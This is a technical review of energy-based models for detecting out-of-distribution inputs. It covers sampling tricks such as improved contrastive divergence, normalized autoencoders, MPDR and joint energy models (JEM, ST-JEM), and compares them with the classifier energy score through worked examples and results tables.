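Du and colleagues changed how IGEBM is sampled and trained. The sampler follows the slope of the energy, so changing the network's weights also changes where the negative samples end up. The usual gradient ignores this and treats the samples as fixed images. Accounting for it adds a term that Hinton considered negligible and most later work left out. Du and colleagues measured the term during training on CIFAR-10 and found that it was not negligible. They argue that without this term, the network can learn an energy surface that is hard to sample from.

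They account for the effect with an additional loss:

sampler loss = average energy of the samples − entropy of the samples

Entropy measures how spread out the samples are. In the earlier example, three inputs have energies 0, 1 and 3 and probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A sampler that always returns the first input has an average energy of 0 and an entropy of 0, so its loss is 0. One that returns all three equally often has a loss of 1.333 − 1.099 = 0.234. A sampler that matches the model's probabilities has a loss of 0.365 − 0.714 = −0.349, the lowest possible. Minimizing energy alone would favour the first sampler, which never gives the network the other two inputs.

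For images, Du and colleagues backpropagate through the last Langevin step to reduce the samples' energy. They estimate entropy from the distance between each sample and its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. Such estimates are inaccurate for high-dimensional data, but this one only has to keep the samples from collapsing onto one image.

They also randomly flip, rescale, blur and change the colours of images from the buffer before each chain continues. A mirrored photograph shows the same content but can be far from the original in pixel space, so a chain of small steps would rarely reach it. Finally, they compute the energy as the sum of three terms, one each for the image at full, half and quarter resolution.

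The new model had an AUROC of 0.91 on SVHN, 0.88 on Textures and 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Only the blended images became harder to detect, with AUROC falling from 0.70 to 0.65.

The ablation measures image quality rather than detection, so it is difficult to say which change improved detection. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. Augmentation reduced the FID from 170 to 134, then the three resolutions reduced it to 54, the energy part of the new loss to 33 and the entropy part to 25. Du and colleagues suggest that better exploration removes spurious minima and so improves detection. As some indirect support, they report that following the energy downhill for 1,000 steps turned IGEBM's images into strange colours and textures, while the new model's images still looked natural.

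### Replacing the chain with a trained sampler

VERA, a method by Grathwohl and several of his JEM co-authors, replaces Langevin chains during training with a second network, a generator. The generator turns random numbers into images in a single pass, and these images serve as negatives. It learns to match the energy model, so it must balance low energy against high entropy, as in the three-input example. Du and Mordatch warn that trained samplers tend to cover only part of the distribution, especially when researchers ignore or only approximate the entropy term.

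Du and colleagues list VERA at 0.83 on SVHN, 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and 0.86 on the blended images, where it beats their own model. *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching* (Cui and Han, 2023) lists the same results for SVHN and CIFAR-100, but only 0.33 for CelebA. A model can therefore detect house numbers fairly well and still tend to rank faces as more typical than images like those it was trained on.

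### Reconstruction error as an energy

An autoencoder, like a VAE, compresses an input into a short code with an encoder and rebuilds it with a decoder. The squared difference between input and output, called the reconstruction error, is a common outlier score. It works only if the network badly rebuilds inputs unlike its training data, and often the network rebuilds them well. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST and found that it also rebuilt blank images, letters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

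Ordinary training lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the data but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. Suppose each input x is a single number, the data have mean 0 and variance 2, and the autoencoder multiplies its input by a constant. The best constant is 1, which gives zero error on the data and also on x = 100, which is far from the data.

Yoon and colleagues' normalized autoencoder (NAE) treats the error as an energy:

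p(x) = exp(−error(x) / T) / Z

where T is a temperature that sets how quickly probability falls as the error grows. In the one-number example, a constant of 1 is no longer allowed, because the error would be zero everywhere and Z would be infinite. With T = 1, the maximum-likelihood solution is to multiply by 0.5. The error is then 0.25x², and p(x) is a bell curve with variance 2, like the data. The average error on the data is now 0.5, but the error at x = 100 is 2,500. The autoencoder becomes slightly worse at rebuilding the data and far worse at rebuilding outliers.

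For images, training again needs negative samples, and the autoencoder's structure helps find them. Inputs with low reconstruction error should lie close to something the decoder can output. Yoon and colleagues therefore first run a Langevin chain on the short code to look for codes whose decoded images have low energy. A second chain then starts from the decoded image and adjusts its pixels. They call this way of starting the second chain on-manifold initialization, where the manifold is the set of all images the decoder can produce. It can find an outlier that is far from the data but still reconstructed well, and training then raises that outlier's reconstruction error.

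They tested it by training on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treating the remaining digit as the outsider. The table gives AUROC for two of the hardest digits and the average over all ten:

| Model | Digit 1 held out | Digit 9 held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| NAE, contrastive divergence | 0.098 | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| NAE, persistent contrastive divergence | 0.114 | 0.544 | 0.682 |
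| NAE, on-manifold initialization | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| IGEBM | 0.401 | 0.522 | 0.672 |

The three normalized autoencoders define their energy in the same way but differ in where they start the sampling chains that produce negative samples. With the standard starting points, they detect out-of-distribution inputs no better than a plain autoencoder. This is the clearest evidence so far that almost all of the gain comes from the choice of negative samples.

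The NAE trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.920 on SVHN, 0.887 on CelebA and 0.963 on plain grey images. A plain autoencoder with the same architecture scored 0.175, 0.655 and 0.006. Yoon and colleagues chose their settings using MNIST digits as known outliers, which may have raised the NAE's scores on other simple images. They did not test CIFAR-100. The method depends on first training the model as an ordinary autoencoder. In a shorter experiment with digit 9 held out, the AUROC was 0.552 without this pre-training and 0.945 after 50 epochs.

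The NAE detects out-of-distribution inputs well, even though its samples are mediocre. Its generated faces had an FID of 94, compared with 48 for an ordinary VAE (lower is better).

### Perturbing data along a manifold

The NAE has to use an autoencoder as its energy. *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Noh and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with Manifold Projection-Diffusion Recovery (MPDR). The energy can be any network, and separately trained autoencoders only help to produce the negative samples.

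MPDR builds on recovery likelihood, which trains a model to recover an image from a copy corrupted with Gaussian noise. The negative samples must be plausible originals for the corrupted image, so the sampling chain stays close to that image and sampling is stable. Yoon and colleagues argue that this also limits detection, since the negatives cover too little of image space. Pixel noise mostly produces grainy versions of the training images, from which the model learns little about realistic out-of-distribution images.

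MPDR adds the noise to the code instead. It encodes a training image as z, adds Gaussian noise of size σ to get z̃, and decodes the result, which changes properties such as colour or shape. The negatives then come from a modified energy:

E(x) + ‖z̃ − encoder(x)‖² / 2σ²

The first term favours images with low energy under the current model, and the second keeps each negative's code near z̃. As with the NAE, a short chain on the code finds a starting point for the chain on pixels, but MPDR needs no replay buffer. MPDR varies the noise size between 0.05 and 0.3 and can combine several autoencoders with different code lengths, so that one poor choice of either does not determine the result. For CIFAR-10 these autoencoders had only about 1.5 to 3 million parameters each.

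With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible energy function, the method recovers the correct density whichever autoencoder supplies the noise. In practice, Yoon and colleagues report that the choice of autoencoder and noise strongly affects performance. They report strong results on images, feature vectors and sound recordings. Their held-out-digit test uses the area under the precision-recall curve, so its scores cannot be compared with the AUROC values above. They acknowledge that nobody has formally analysed why energy-based models detect anomalies better than other generative models, but suggest it is probably because training explicitly raises the energy of negative samples.

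### Uneven results across datasets

Cui and Han combine Langevin chains with a trained generator. The generator proposes an image and 30 Langevin steps refine it. The generator then learns from both the refined samples and the real data, with a third network inferring the codes behind the images. Their comparison also includes the divergence triangle, which trains a similar trio of networks without chains, and VAEBM, which combines a VAE with an energy-based model. All the models below learned from CIFAR-10 without labels:

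| Model | FID | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM | 38.2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Divergence triangle | 30.1 | 0.68 | – | 0.56 |
| VERA | 27.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Improved contrastive divergence | 25.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | – |
| VAEBM | 12.2 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Dual-MCMC (Cui and Han) | 9.3 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The models use different networks, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the ranking depends heavily on the test set. Cui and Han's model is the best on SVHN and CelebA but scores only 0.64 on CIFAR-100. VERA is better than IGEBM on SVHN and CIFAR-100 but much worse on CelebA.

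Better image generation does not explain the results on CIFAR-100 either. The two models with the most realistic images, dual-MCMC and VAEBM, do worse there than VERA and improved contrastive divergence. Photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 look alike and differ mainly in which objects they show. Unlike joint training with labels, these training objectives give the network no information about which objects matter, so the 0.83 from improved contrastive divergence is surprising. Its augmentations may have made the energy depend more on image content, but this is a guess, because no ablation tests their effect on detection.

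### Combining energy with reconstruction error

Outside images, reconstruction error and energy can be useful together. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) compares an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the energy of a deep Boltzmann machine, a classical energy-based model with layers of binary hidden units. The energy is computed after replacing each hidden unit with an estimate of its expected value. One dataset describes 45,211 bank customers and treats the 11.7% who subscribed to a deposit as anomalies. The other contains network connections, 10% of which are denial-of-service attacks.

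Over 20 runs on the bank data, the energy averaged an AUROC of 0.713 and the autoencoder 0.731, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the network data, both were close to 0.99. Niimi then averaged each input's percentile ranks by energy and by reconstruction error, so an input at the 90th and 60th percentiles gets 75. This raised the AUROC over the autoencoder alone by 0.014 on the bank data and 0.002 on the network data, and both gains were significant. Combining the autoencoder with any of seven other standard detectors gave worse results than using the autoencoder alone.

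Niimi concludes that energy and reconstruction error are complementary, but some of the benefit may come from adding a different kind of model rather than from using an energy. The Boltzmann machine's own reconstruction error also helped the autoencoder, adding as much as the energy did on the network data and 0.004 on the bank data, though the second gain was not significant (p = 0.09). Niimi also chose the Boltzmann machine's size by its AUROC on the bank data in a preliminary run, which may inflate the results on that data.

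Training took 11 to 17 times as long as for the autoencoder, although scoring new inputs was faster. The study is modest evidence that an energy can improve a reconstruction-based detector, because it used only two datasets and reduced each numerical column to about five bins.

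## A classifier trained as a joint energy model (JEM)

Most models that learned from images alone struggled to tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, and labels supply some of the information they lacked. Grathwohl and colleagues reinterpreted a classifier's outputs so that one network learns from labels and also models how images are distributed. Their joint energy-based model (JEM), trained on CIFAR-10, reached an AUROC of 0.67 on CIFAR-100 when it ranked images by density, compared with 0.50 for IGEBM. An ordinary classifier that ranks images by confidence reached 0.85.

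### Logits as energies

A classifier with K classes turns an image x into K numbers, the logits f(x)[1] to f(x)[K]. The softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

where the sum runs over all labels y′. JEM treats each logit as minus the energy of the image and one label together, E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]. The definition of an energy-based model then gives

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

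where Z covers every label and every possible image. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z, so E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves exactly the softmax above. The new reading therefore changes nothing about how the network classifies.

Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits 5, 2 and 1, and another image the logits 2, −1 and −2. The second set is the first with 3 subtracted from each number. The softmax gives both images the same class probabilities, 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Their energies are −5.07 and −2.07, which makes the first image e³, or about 20, times as probable under the joint model. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends only on the softmax, so it does not directly constrain this shift in the logits, but JEM trains it.

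### The training loss

The log-likelihood of an image and its label splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first is what every classifier maximizes. The second needs negative samples from the model. One update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x).
2. Draw starting images from the replay buffer, and replace 5% of them with random noise.
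3. Move each starting image through 20 Langevin steps that lower E(x).
4. Compute the generative loss, which is the average energy of the real images minus the average energy of the samples.
5. Add the two losses, update the weights and put the samples back in the buffer.

The original paper's pseudocode adds a generative term that has to be subtracted when minimizing the loss, so code copied from it will have the wrong sign on that term.

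Suppose the image with logits 5, 2 and 1 belongs to the first class, and a sample has logits 1, 1 and 0, so its energy is −1.86. The cross-entropy is 0.07 and the generative loss is −5.07 + 1.86 = −3.20, for a total of −3.14. The same total comes from the correct logit and the sample's energy alone, −5 + 1.86. When both terms use the same images with equal weight, the real image's energy cancels, and the loss is

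−f(x)[y] − E(sample)

The combined loss raises the correct logit on real images but does not directly lower the wrong ones. It directly lowers logits only on the samples. Grathwohl and colleagues split the loss into log p(x) and log p(y|x) because short sampling chains bias the gradient of log p(x), and they wanted at least the gradient of the classification term, log p(y|x), to be exact. That gradient is exact, but bad samples still affect the classifier through the weights that the two terms share.

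Choosing a label first and then sampling an image for it gave better-looking images than sampling from p(x) directly, but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 (91.2% versus 92.9%).

### Factoring the other way

Earlier energy models with labels, including a version of IGEBM, split the likelihood as log p(x|y) + log p(y). Each class then has its own density with its own partition function:

p(x|y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z(y)

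Adding 10 to the "frog" logit of every image multiplies the numerator and Z(frog) by the same factor, so p(x|frog) does not change and training does not correct the shift. But a softmax over the raw logits would label almost everything a frog. Classifying correctly would require the ten values of Z(y), which nobody can compute.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained their network with this objective as a test. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%, below IGEBM's 49.1%, and its FID worsened from 38.4 to 61.8.

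### Accuracy, samples and calibration

JEM uses a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, without batch normalization. Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalization to rule out randomness in early experiments, and later trained joint models with it successfully. Training JEM for 150 epochs took about 36 hours on one GPU. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for the plain network with batch normalization, though most of that gap comes from removing batch normalization. On SVHN, JEM reached 96.7%, essentially the same as the 96.6% of the plain network without batch normalization.

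JEM's FID of 38.4 is close to IGEBM's 37.9, while two dedicated image generators in the same table score about 25. These comparisons are rough because FID depends on the code used to compute it. Glow's FID is 48.9 in the main table, but 107 when computed with the code used for JEM.

The clearest benefit to the classifier was better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every prediction but is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 20%.

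*Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications* (Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues, 2023) lists an expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 of 22.3% for the plain network and 4.9% for JEM, though JEM's accuracy was two points lower. On CIFAR-10, where the plain network was already well calibrated, the listed ECE is 2.7% for the plain network and 2.9% for JEM.

With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, JEM again reduced both calibration error (from 18.2% to 13.7%) and accuracy (from 78.0% to 74.9%). Grathwohl and colleagues then also trained the generative term on the rest of the training set, without labels. Calibration improved further, but to their surprise accuracy did not.

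### Reading the detection table

Grathwohl and colleagues tried three detection scores on models trained on CIFAR-10. The first is log p(x), which ranks images by energy. The second is the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its chosen label. The third is the gradient norm, which measures how steeply log p(x) changes around the image. The last column of the table contains blends of two CIFAR-10 images.

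| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | IGEBM | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| log p(x) | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maximum softmax | Plain classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Maximum softmax | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gradient norm | IGEBM | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gradient norm | JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

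With density as the score, JEM does better than IGEBM on every set except the blends, and far better than Glow on SVHN, where Glow scores 0.05. But the plain classifier's confidence, which needs no generative training, does better than JEM's density on all four sets except CelebA.

Comparing JEM's confidence with a plain classifier's confidence isolates the effect of joint training better. JEM scores 0.17 higher on CelebA and 0.02 higher on CIFAR-100, but 0.04 lower on SVHN and 0.02 lower on the blends. JEM therefore improves detection in two ways. Its density detects unfamiliar images better than the densities of earlier generative models, and its confidence detects faces much better than a plain classifier's. The table does not support the stronger claim that a joint model's density detects unfamiliar images better than a plain classifier can.

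The paper's appendix adds two simple test sets, random noise and a blank image. JEM's density detects all the noise but scores 0.51 on the blank image, about the same as guessing. JEM's confidence scores 0.84 on the blank image but only 0.41 on noise, so JEM tends to be more confident about noise than about photographs. The plain classifier's confidence scores 0.99 on the blank image and 0.97 on noise. Across all six sets, the plain classifier's confidence averages 0.86, compared with 0.83 for JEM's gradient norm, 0.76 for JEM's confidence and 0.71 for JEM's density.

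A plain classifier also has logits, and therefore an energy, but the table does not include its score. Without that score, readers cannot tell from these results how much of the 0.67 on SVHN or CIFAR-100 comes from the generative term and how much from training with labels.

Grathwohl and colleagues sorted JEM's own samples by log p(x) and found that the top 100 were all cars. Within each class, the highest-density samples showed a centred object on a white background, while the lowest-density ones had colourful backgrounds such as forest. This resembles Serrà and colleagues' finding that Glow and PixelCNN++ assign higher likelihoods to simple images, although JEM was trained with labels.

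### The gradient-norm score

The third score is

s(x) = −‖∇ log p(x)‖ = −‖∇E(x)‖

where the gradient is with respect to the pixels. It costs one backward pass and does not require Z. The score treats a large gradient as a sign that the image sits on a narrow spike of high density, outside the typical set.

This reasoning works for a narrow spike but not for a broad peak. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the gradient of log p at x is −x, so its length is the distance from the centre. That length is 55 for a typical sample and zero at the centre. The centre would therefore get the most typical score, though samples almost never fall there. Something similar may happen with IGEBM and the blank image, where the gradient norm has an AUROC of 0.0.

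For JEM, the score works better than the density on every set in the table, and its results are unusually even, ranging from 0.78 to 0.83. For IGEBM, it raises the result on SVHN from 0.63 to 0.84 but lowers the results on CelebA and the blends. JEM's higher result on CIFAR-100 (0.82, compared with 0.55 for IGEBM) may be due to its use of labels, though the two models also differ in architecture and training.

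### Repeating the experiment

These detection results came from single models. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, trained JEM twice, changing only the random seed between runs. The settings were the original ones with one notable exception: both runs used 40 Langevin steps per update from the start, while Grathwohl and colleagues sometimes switched to 40 when training became unstable.

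The two runs reached 92.88% and 92.45% accuracy, so the classifier reproduces well. The FID was about 45, six points worse than the original. On SVHN, ranking by energy gave AUROCs of 0.568 and 0.608 instead of 0.67, and these were the best of seven checkpoints that Knopov measured in each run. Some of them are below:

| Epoch | 25 | 45 | 65 | 85 | 105 | 115 or 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
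| First run, accuracy (%) | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| First run, AUROC on SVHN | 0.486 | 0.424 | 0.558 | 0.418 | 0.568 | 0.497 |
| Second run, accuracy (%) | 89.1 | 90.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Second run, AUROC on SVHN | 0.348 | 0.338 | 0.544 | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.608 |

At the start of both runs, the model rated house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 images, an error Glow also makes. The AUROC then rose steadily in the second run but kept moving above and below 0.5 in the first. Between epochs 65 and 85 of the first run, accuracy changed by about 0.1 points while the AUROC fell by 0.14.

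This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use JEM's energy to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A reversed ranking can't be detected from accuracy, and choosing a checkpoint by its AUROC requires examples of those inputs. Two runs are too few to estimate how often the original 0.67 would recur, but Knopov's results suggest it was lucky.

The energy did better on other test sets, scoring about 0.63 on CIFAR-100, 0.73 on Textures and 0.77 to 0.79 on two collections of scene photographs.

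### How training collapses

Knopov trained four models, two with Langevin sampling and two with an alternative sampler. Training was stable for more than a hundred epochs, but all four models collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, when the loss grew by three to four orders of magnitude within a single epoch. In the two runs that logged the collapse, test accuracy dropped to between 12% and 24%. The gradient norm reached 75,000 in one run and 84,000 in the other, compared with a maximum of 31.8 in normal epochs after the first.

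The average energies in those two runs suggest that the samples caused the collapses. The samples' average energy was about −0.3 in the last stable epochs and jumped to about 37 or 38 in the collapse. The energy of real images rose only to 0.6 in one run and 1.0 in the other, and training accuracy stayed above 99%. This fits Grathwohl and colleagues' explanation that the buffer supplies a sample with abnormally high energy, which produces a huge gradient. Knopov did not keep the records needed to identify the sample, so the cause remains unproven. A high learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all four collapses came after the last scheduled reduction in the rate.

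The alternative sampler, a predictor-corrector method, alternates plain gradient steps with noisy Langevin steps. In diffusion models, the predictor moves a sample from one noise level to the next. JEM has only one noise level, so that step would have zero length, and Knopov replaced it with a plain step down the energy gradient. The change made no reliable difference to detection. Over five test sets, the average AUROC was 0.708 with the new sampler and 0.702 with Langevin sampling, a smaller difference than that between the new sampler's two runs. Images generated from pure noise were slightly worse with the new sampler, with an FID of 57.8 instead of 52.9.

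Knopov also ran the samplers on the test images before scoring them, to see whether lowering an image's energy made out-of-distribution images easier to detect. Detection got worse in all ten comparisons. On SVHN, 20 Langevin steps reduced the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.500.

Each run took 27 to 31 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Knopov estimates that showing that two samplers are equivalent to within 0.01 AUROC would take about 12 runs of each, or 680 GPU-hours in total. This may be why few papers on JEM report more than one run.

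### Attempts to stabilize JEM

Xiulong Yang and Shihao Ji changed both the training procedure and the architecture in *JEM++* (2021). They report better accuracy, stability and speed than the original JEM, and state-of-the-art results in most of their tests, which included out-of-distribution detection. They left the trade-off between classification accuracy and image quality unresolved. With Qing Su, they published SADA-JEM in 2023, which Knopov describes as a change to the architecture that keeps Langevin sampling. VERA instead replaces the sampling chains with a trained generator.

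Sustek and colleagues kept the chains but reduced the damage a bad sample can do. Ordinary JEM training gives every sample equal weight, however implausible it is. Their version, ST-JEM, adds a term for p(x|y) to the usual classification loss and approximates it within each batch:

p(x|y) ≈ exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x_j)[y])

The sum runs over the real images in the batch and the generated samples. For a given label, the network has to pick out the right image, just as a classifier picks out the right label for an image. Suppose the real image has a logit of 5 for its class, and two samples have logits of 4 and −40. The samples' weights in the gradient are 0.27 and practically zero, so the one with the extreme energy has almost no effect. JEM would weight both samples equally. Because the real image also appears in the denominator, the ratio can never exceed one, and the loss cannot diverge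 as it can in JEM.

The term p(x|y) reduced accuracy to 30.1% when Grathwohl and colleagues used it without a classification loss. Here the classification loss fixes the offsets between classes.

Sustek and colleagues report that training no longer diverges. They could not get the original JEM to train, so the table uses its published figures. The last row shows their method without generated samples, using only the other images in the batch as negatives.

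| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) | ECE, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier (Grathwohl and colleagues) | 93.6 | 74.2 | 22.3 |
| Plain classifier (Sustek and colleagues) | 93.5 | 72.0 | 22.6 |
| JEM | 92.9 | 72.2 | 4.9 |
| ST-JEM | 93.9 | 75.7 | 11.6 |
| ST-JEM without samples | 94.2 | 76.7 | 7.6 |

ST-JEM is more accurate than the plain classifier, but the version without samples is slightly better still, so Sustek and colleagues credit the gain to the new loss and not to generative modelling. Increasing the number of samples per batch from 2 to 32 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.0% to 74.3%, and accuracy often fell as the generated images improved. They suspect that the network is too small for both tasks, which supports the worry that the two objectives compete for capacity.

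The new weights make training more stable, but even with perfect sampling they would most strongly lower the probability of samples to which the model already assigns the highest probability, so the method no longer follows the gradient of the true likelihood. The trained model is also less well calibrated than JEM on CIFAR-100. The paper has no detection results, so it is unknown whether the model's energy still ranks unfamiliar images correctly. The method did allow Sustek and colleagues to train JEM on speech, which they had been unable to do without it.

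### Joint models of tabular data

Nearly all work on JEM uses images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) tested joint models on 29 tabular datasets, five of them large and 24 with at most 2,000 rows. One of the models was JEM with its usual sampler, adapted to handle categorical as well as numerical columns.

A second model, JEM-ED, replaces the sampler with energy discrepancy. This method adds noise to a real row, adds noise again to get several altered rows, and trains the network to give the original a lower energy than the altered ones. It can compute all the energies in parallel, without running chains during training. The table compares both JEM models with a neural network of the same design trained only to classify, and with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees.

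| Model | Accuracy, large tables (%) | ECE, large tables (%) | Accuracy, small tables (%) | ECE, small tables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.3 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 14.6 |
| JEM | 82.7 | 4.2 | 83.2 | 7.7 |
| JEM-ED | 85.4 | 1.5 | 82.9 | 12.1 |
| XGBoost | 85.4 | 1.0 | 84.0 | 5.6 |

On small tabular datasets, JEM halves the calibration error and raises accuracy by a point. JEM also improved calibration on CIFAR-100, but it lost accuracy there. On large tabular datasets, JEM makes both calibration and accuracy worse, while JEM-ED is about as good as the plain network. d'Hondt and colleagues suggest that the generative term acts as a regularizer that limits overfitting when data are scarce. They made little use of other protections against overfitting, such as dropout or early stopping, so a simpler method might have helped the plain network just as much.

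The energy models were weak generators. d'Hondt and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish generated rows from real ones and converted its performance into a score, with values near 1 meaning that the classifier could not tell them apart. On the large tables, real data scored 0.996, JEM-ED 0.160 and JEM 0.104. For most computing budgets, a separate classifier and generator did at least as well as the best joint model of any kind.

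The study did not test out-of-distribution detection. JEM-ED takes much less computation to train than JEM on the large tables, but its negatives are noisy copies of real rows, and Yoon and colleagues found in image experiments that negatives close to the data can leave low-energy regions elsewhere uncorrected. A joint classifier trained this way would therefore need its own detection tests before anyone relied on its energy to reject unfamiliar records.

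## The energy score computed from an ordinary classifier

Grathwohl and colleagues scored their plain classifier only by its confidence, although its logits also define an energy. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested that energy in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) and found that it can detect unfamiliar images without generative training. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, the energy reached an AUROC of 0.91 on SVHN, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA. JEM's density, which comes from the same formula applied to a network trained with a generative term, had scored 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75.

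A NeurIPS reviewer of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) noticed this gap. For a given network, JEM's log p(x) and the energy rank images the same way, so the difference must come from how the networks were trained. The published paper has no experiment that changes only the training objective. The two groups' networks also differ in other settings, and in Knopov's repeat runs JEM's energy varied a lot from one epoch to the next. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the generative term made the energy a better detector, and the term may have made it a worse one.

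### From logits to a score

The score is the energy that JEM uses, E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y]), where the sum runs over the classes. Its relation to the classifier's confidence takes one line. The largest softmax probability is the exponential of the largest logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so taking logarithms gives

log max p(y|x) = E(x) + largest logit

Suppose one image has the logits 11, 3 and 2 and another has 7, −1 and −2. Each logit is 4 lower for the second image, so the softmax gives both images a confidence of 0.9995. Their energies are −11.0005 and −7.0005. Adding each image's largest logit to its energy removes this difference and gives −0.0005, the logarithm of 0.9995, for both.

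Liu and colleagues argue that adding the largest logit to the energy makes confidence a poor detector. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel. The researchers show an image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The two scores also treat ambiguity differently. When several classes fit an image equally well, its confidence is low, but each additional high logit lowers its energy. An image with the logits 7, 7 and 7 has a confidence of only 0.33, but its energy is −8.10, lower than that of the image with 7, −1 and −2.

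Liu and colleagues also support the score with histograms, in which confidence values cluster near 1 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while energies spread out smoothly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the images. Stretching the confidence scale would smooth the histogram without changing either metric. The energy can improve these metrics only by ordering the images differently.

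The formula can include a temperature T, which divides the logits before they are exponentiated and multiplies the final result. Raising T from 1 to 1,000 made detection worse. Liu and colleagues therefore leave it at 1, so the score has no settings to tune.

### A large gain on one measure and a small one on the other

The main test used a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Places365, LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs. Papers on this score usually give AUROC as a percentage, so 91.88 below means 0.9188.

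| Test set | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Mean | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

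The paper's abstract reports the 18-point fall in mean FPR95. Mean AUROC rises by only one point, and on Textures and SVHN it falls even though FPR95 improves. This can happen because FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds. The energy detector accepts fewer textures than the confidence detector at the FPR95 threshold, so it must accept more at some stricter thresholds. Some textures therefore have lower energy than many ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

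The results also depend on the choice of test sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, leaves out the resized LSUN images because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Of the six sets in the table, it includes only Textures, SVHN and Places365. On those three, the energy score improves mean FPR95 from 55.8 to 42.8 but worsens mean AUROC from 89.5 to 88.7.

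With CIFAR-100 as the training set, replacing confidence with energy lowered mean FPR95 from 80.41 to 73.60 and raised mean AUROC from 75.53 to 79.56. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from the cropped LSUN images, on which it fell from 66.54 to 35.32. Without them, the mean fell only from 83.2 to 81.3, so the detector still accepted about four in five unfamiliar images. Energy did better with SVHN as the training set, beating confidence on both measures for all six test sets. As with the density models, detection was easier when the training set was SVHN than when it was CIFAR-10.

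### Whether the score follows density

Liu and colleagues describe their score as provably aligned with the density of the inputs. They argue that cross-entropy training raises the correct logit on training images. Since the energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit, training lowers the energy of familiar images.

Liu and colleagues are right about the direction in which cross-entropy pushes the energy, but the loss leaves the average logit free. For each class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is the predicted probability, minus one for the correct class, so the gradients always sum to zero. Take an image with the logits 2, 1 and 0 whose correct class is the first. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the gradients are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Changing the logits by one full gradient step gives 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090. The energy falls from −2.41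 to −2.59, but the average logit is still exactly 1. JEM trains this average with its generative term.

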